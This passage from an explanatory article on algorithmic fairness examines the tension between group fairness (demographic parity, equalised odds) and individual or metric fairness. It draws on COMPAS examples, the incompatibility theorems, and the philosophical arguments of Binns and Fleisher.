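so $a=b$, and credit scores can't affect who sees which advert.

Without parity, however, a hostile lender could replace the worse advert with one designed to drive away 90% of $S$ but only 10% of $T$, and still satisfy metric fairness.

Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping parity and metric fairness within each group, but relaxing metric fairness between groups. Their method matches each member of $S$ to members of $T$ and gives that member the average of the matches' chances. In this example, low scorers in $S$ would see the better advert with probability 8/9, while low scorers in $T$ would never see it. Violations between groups are small on average when the groups are close, but the violations in this example are very large.

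Parity alone doesn't stop a classifier from treating similar people differently. If each group contains two nearly identical applicants and a bank accepts one from each pair, both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can also happen after applicants have changed their features to get a better decision. Parity also lets a firm pass an audit by interviewing enough minority candidates, without looking for the strongest ones. Dwork and colleagues warn that this practice could help to justify later discrimination.

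### Equalised odds by changing decisions at random

Equalised odds can also require different treatment for people with the same record. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) describes the standard post-processing method, which calculates a probability of reversing the decision for each combination of group and original decision, then reverses decisions at random according to those probabilities.

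Applying the method to ProPublica's COMPAS counts shows what this means for individuals. These are the reversals that equalise both error rates with the fewest mistakes:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores changed to low | 14.5% | none |
| Low scores changed to higher | none | 19.4% |
| False positive rate afterwards | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| False negative rate afterwards | 38.4% | 38.4% |

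The method changes about 630 of 6,150 classifications and raises the overall error rate from 34.9% to 38.4%. A white defendant with a low score now has a 19.4% chance of having it raised, while a black defendant with the same record has no such risk. Under a metric that ignores race, these two people are at distance 0, so metric fairness fails by 19.4 percentage points. About 220 of the white defendants whose scores were raised did not reoffend.

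Other methods use a different score threshold for each group. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, discuss an analysis of COMPAS in which people with equal risk scores are treated alike under a single threshold but not under separate ones. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) tries to reconcile equalised odds with similar treatment. According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, its method uses continuous functions that require little computation. A continuous function avoids sudden jumps between similar scores, but people with the same score can still have different chances if each group has its own function.

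### The incompatibility theorems

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, study numerical predictions, such as a student's future grades. Their strict definition of parity requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in every group, and they look for the correction that achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the predictions. If there are equal numbers of men and women, this correction replaces each student's prediction with the average of the men's and women's predictions at that student's percentile within their own group.

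Suppose men's predicted grades average 3.0 and women's 3.4, with the same spread. The correction raises every man's prediction by 0.2 and lowers every woman's by 0.2. A man and a woman who both had a prediction of 3.2 now have 3.4 and 3.0.

The individual constraint requires that, for some fixed $K$,

$$|f(y_1,z_1)-f(y_2,z_2)|\le K|y_1-y_2|,$$

where $y$ is the original prediction, $z$ is the person's group and $f$ is the corrected prediction. For the man and woman at 3.2, the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side is 0.4, so no value of $K$ is large enough. Xu and Strohmer prove that this conflict arises whenever the original predictions lack parity and the correction can handle every possible prediction from every group. They also assume that predictions vary continuously. Correcting only part of the gap doesn't help, as long as the correction is optimal for the amount of disparity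 it leaves. Nor does adding noise to the optimal correction if the noise averages zero or has the same distribution in both groups.

Giving everyone the same prediction satisfies both parity and individual fairness, so the theorems don't rule out every combination of the two. The theorems also don't apply directly to yes-or-no decisions, where the best correction may have to be random.

Parity is compatible with a weaker condition, which requires only that people whose original predictions are within $\epsilon$ of each other have corrected predictions within $\delta$. If the correction moves nobody by more than $L$, two such people can end up at most $\epsilon+2L$ apart. The optimal correction is therefore compatible whenever

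$$L\le\frac{\delta-\epsilon}{2}.$$

In the example, $L=0.2$, so full parity is possible with $\epsilon=0.1$ if $\delta$ is at least 0.5. With $\delta=0.3$, the condition guarantees only half the correction, leaving averages of 3.1 for men and 3.3 for women.

The weaker condition is a substantial concession because it allows the 0.4 gap that full parity still leaves between the man and woman with identical predictions.

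### Experiments that measure both kinds of fairness

Xu and Strohmer tested their approach on 20,454 law students and 1,994 American communities, using linear regression and neural networks. They estimated the largest correction in each case and used it to calculate how much disparity they could remove under a given $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Their estimate of the correction is an upper bound, so in practice it may be possible to remove more disparity.

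Benítez-Peña and colleagues list 16 publications that deal with both individual and group fairness. Nine use the German Credit dataset, nine use Adult and eight use COMPAS, so the evidence comes from a narrow range of problems. Nine of the 16 have public code. Only one systematically analyses the trade-offs between fairness, accuracy and the amount of computation. Running times range from 0.03 seconds to several hours. Xu and Strohmer's method took less than two minutes on the communities data but over an hour on the law student data.

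The review focuses much more on how the methods work than on how much individual fairness is lost for a given reduction in group disparity. In one of the 16 studies, on random seeds, Long and colleagues found that narrowing the gap between groups could make many people's scores less stable. The two kinds of fairness can also improve together, as they tended to for black and white defendants in Jung and colleagues' study with students.

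*Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) describes an inequality index that measures unfairness between groups and within them on the same scale, by splitting the inequality in people's benefits into two parts. A common version of the index is half the variance of the benefits divided by the square of their average. If a classifier accepts half the people, and acceptance counts as a benefit of 1 and rejection as 0, the index is 0.5. Demographic parity between two groups makes the between-group part zero, so all 0.5 comes from inequality within the groups. Wu and colleagues note that reducing one part may increase the other.

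### A conflict of principle or of assumptions

Suppose an employer adjusts a hiring model to select more women, and a rejected man complains that some of them had very similar qualifications to his. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two disagree about why men's and women's records differ, and that their dispute isn't a clash between two principles of fairness. Either view of the difference can lead to a group constraint or an individual one.

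| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual constraint | Group constraint |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | metric based on the records as they stand | equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | metric adjusted for group disadvantage | demographic parity |

Binns gives the example of a university that believes disadvantage lowers group A's admissions test scores by an average of 100 points. It could treat an applicant from group A with 1,500 points as similar to one from group B with 1,600. Metric fairness would then allow the same choices that an applicant from group B might object to under demographic parity.

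Adjusting the metric also removes the conflict in the predicted grades example. If a man with a prediction of 3.0 counts as similar to a woman with 3.4, the optimal correction gives both 3.2. Xu and Strohmer's theorem still holds, but it depends on comparing people by their original predictions.

This supports Binns's view, although the adjusted metric still ignores differences within each group. A 100-point adjustment for everyone in group A also helps a member who had expensive private tuition, and may do too little for someone who faced much greater disadvantage than average. Binns accepts that the assumptions behind such adjustments are hard to establish, and that people can reasonably question whether an institution should have the power to make them.

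He also doubts that metric fairness treats people as individuals in any deep sense. It still gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features, so he considers it a form of generalisation about very narrowly defined groups. Someone who believes each case should be judged on its own may have to reject automated decisions altogether.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, objects to treating metric fairness as the definition of fairness. A university that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but it wrongs the applicants who could have succeeded there. A court that raises everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason also wrongs people while treating similar people similarly.

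Fleisher also argues that choosing a metric requires moral judgments about fairness, so we can't use the metric to settle what is fair. One university might favour white applicants because racism on campus makes them more likely to graduate, while another adds points to black applicants' test scores to make up for disadvantage. Each could construct a metric under which its policy satisfies the constraint. Asking people to judge similarity doesn't fully solve this, because biases that many of them share won't average out. Some values may also have no common scale. A single number may not capture how two very different applicants compare if neither seems better, even after one improves slightly.

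He concludes that metric fairness is one useful tool among several, and that group measures can detect biases that a learned metric has picked up. This is a stronger reason to use both kinds of constraint than Binns gives, because Binns thinks organisations will usually find a suitable constraint of either kind once they have settled their assumptions.

The constraints also differ in how easily someone can prove a violation. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any breach of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. Under metric fairness, two people's chances of acceptance and the distance between the two people are enough to prove a violation. But no finite list of decisions can show with certainty that a person's error rate over an unlimited range of tasks is too high.

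Average individual fairness does not need a metric, but like equalised odds it relies on true labels. At the university where racism lowers black students' chances of graduating, the records may label as unsuitable an applicant who would have succeeded in a fairer environment. Both constraints would count rejecting that applicant as a correct decision. Checking for demographic parity would at least reveal the gap in admission rates, though not its cause.
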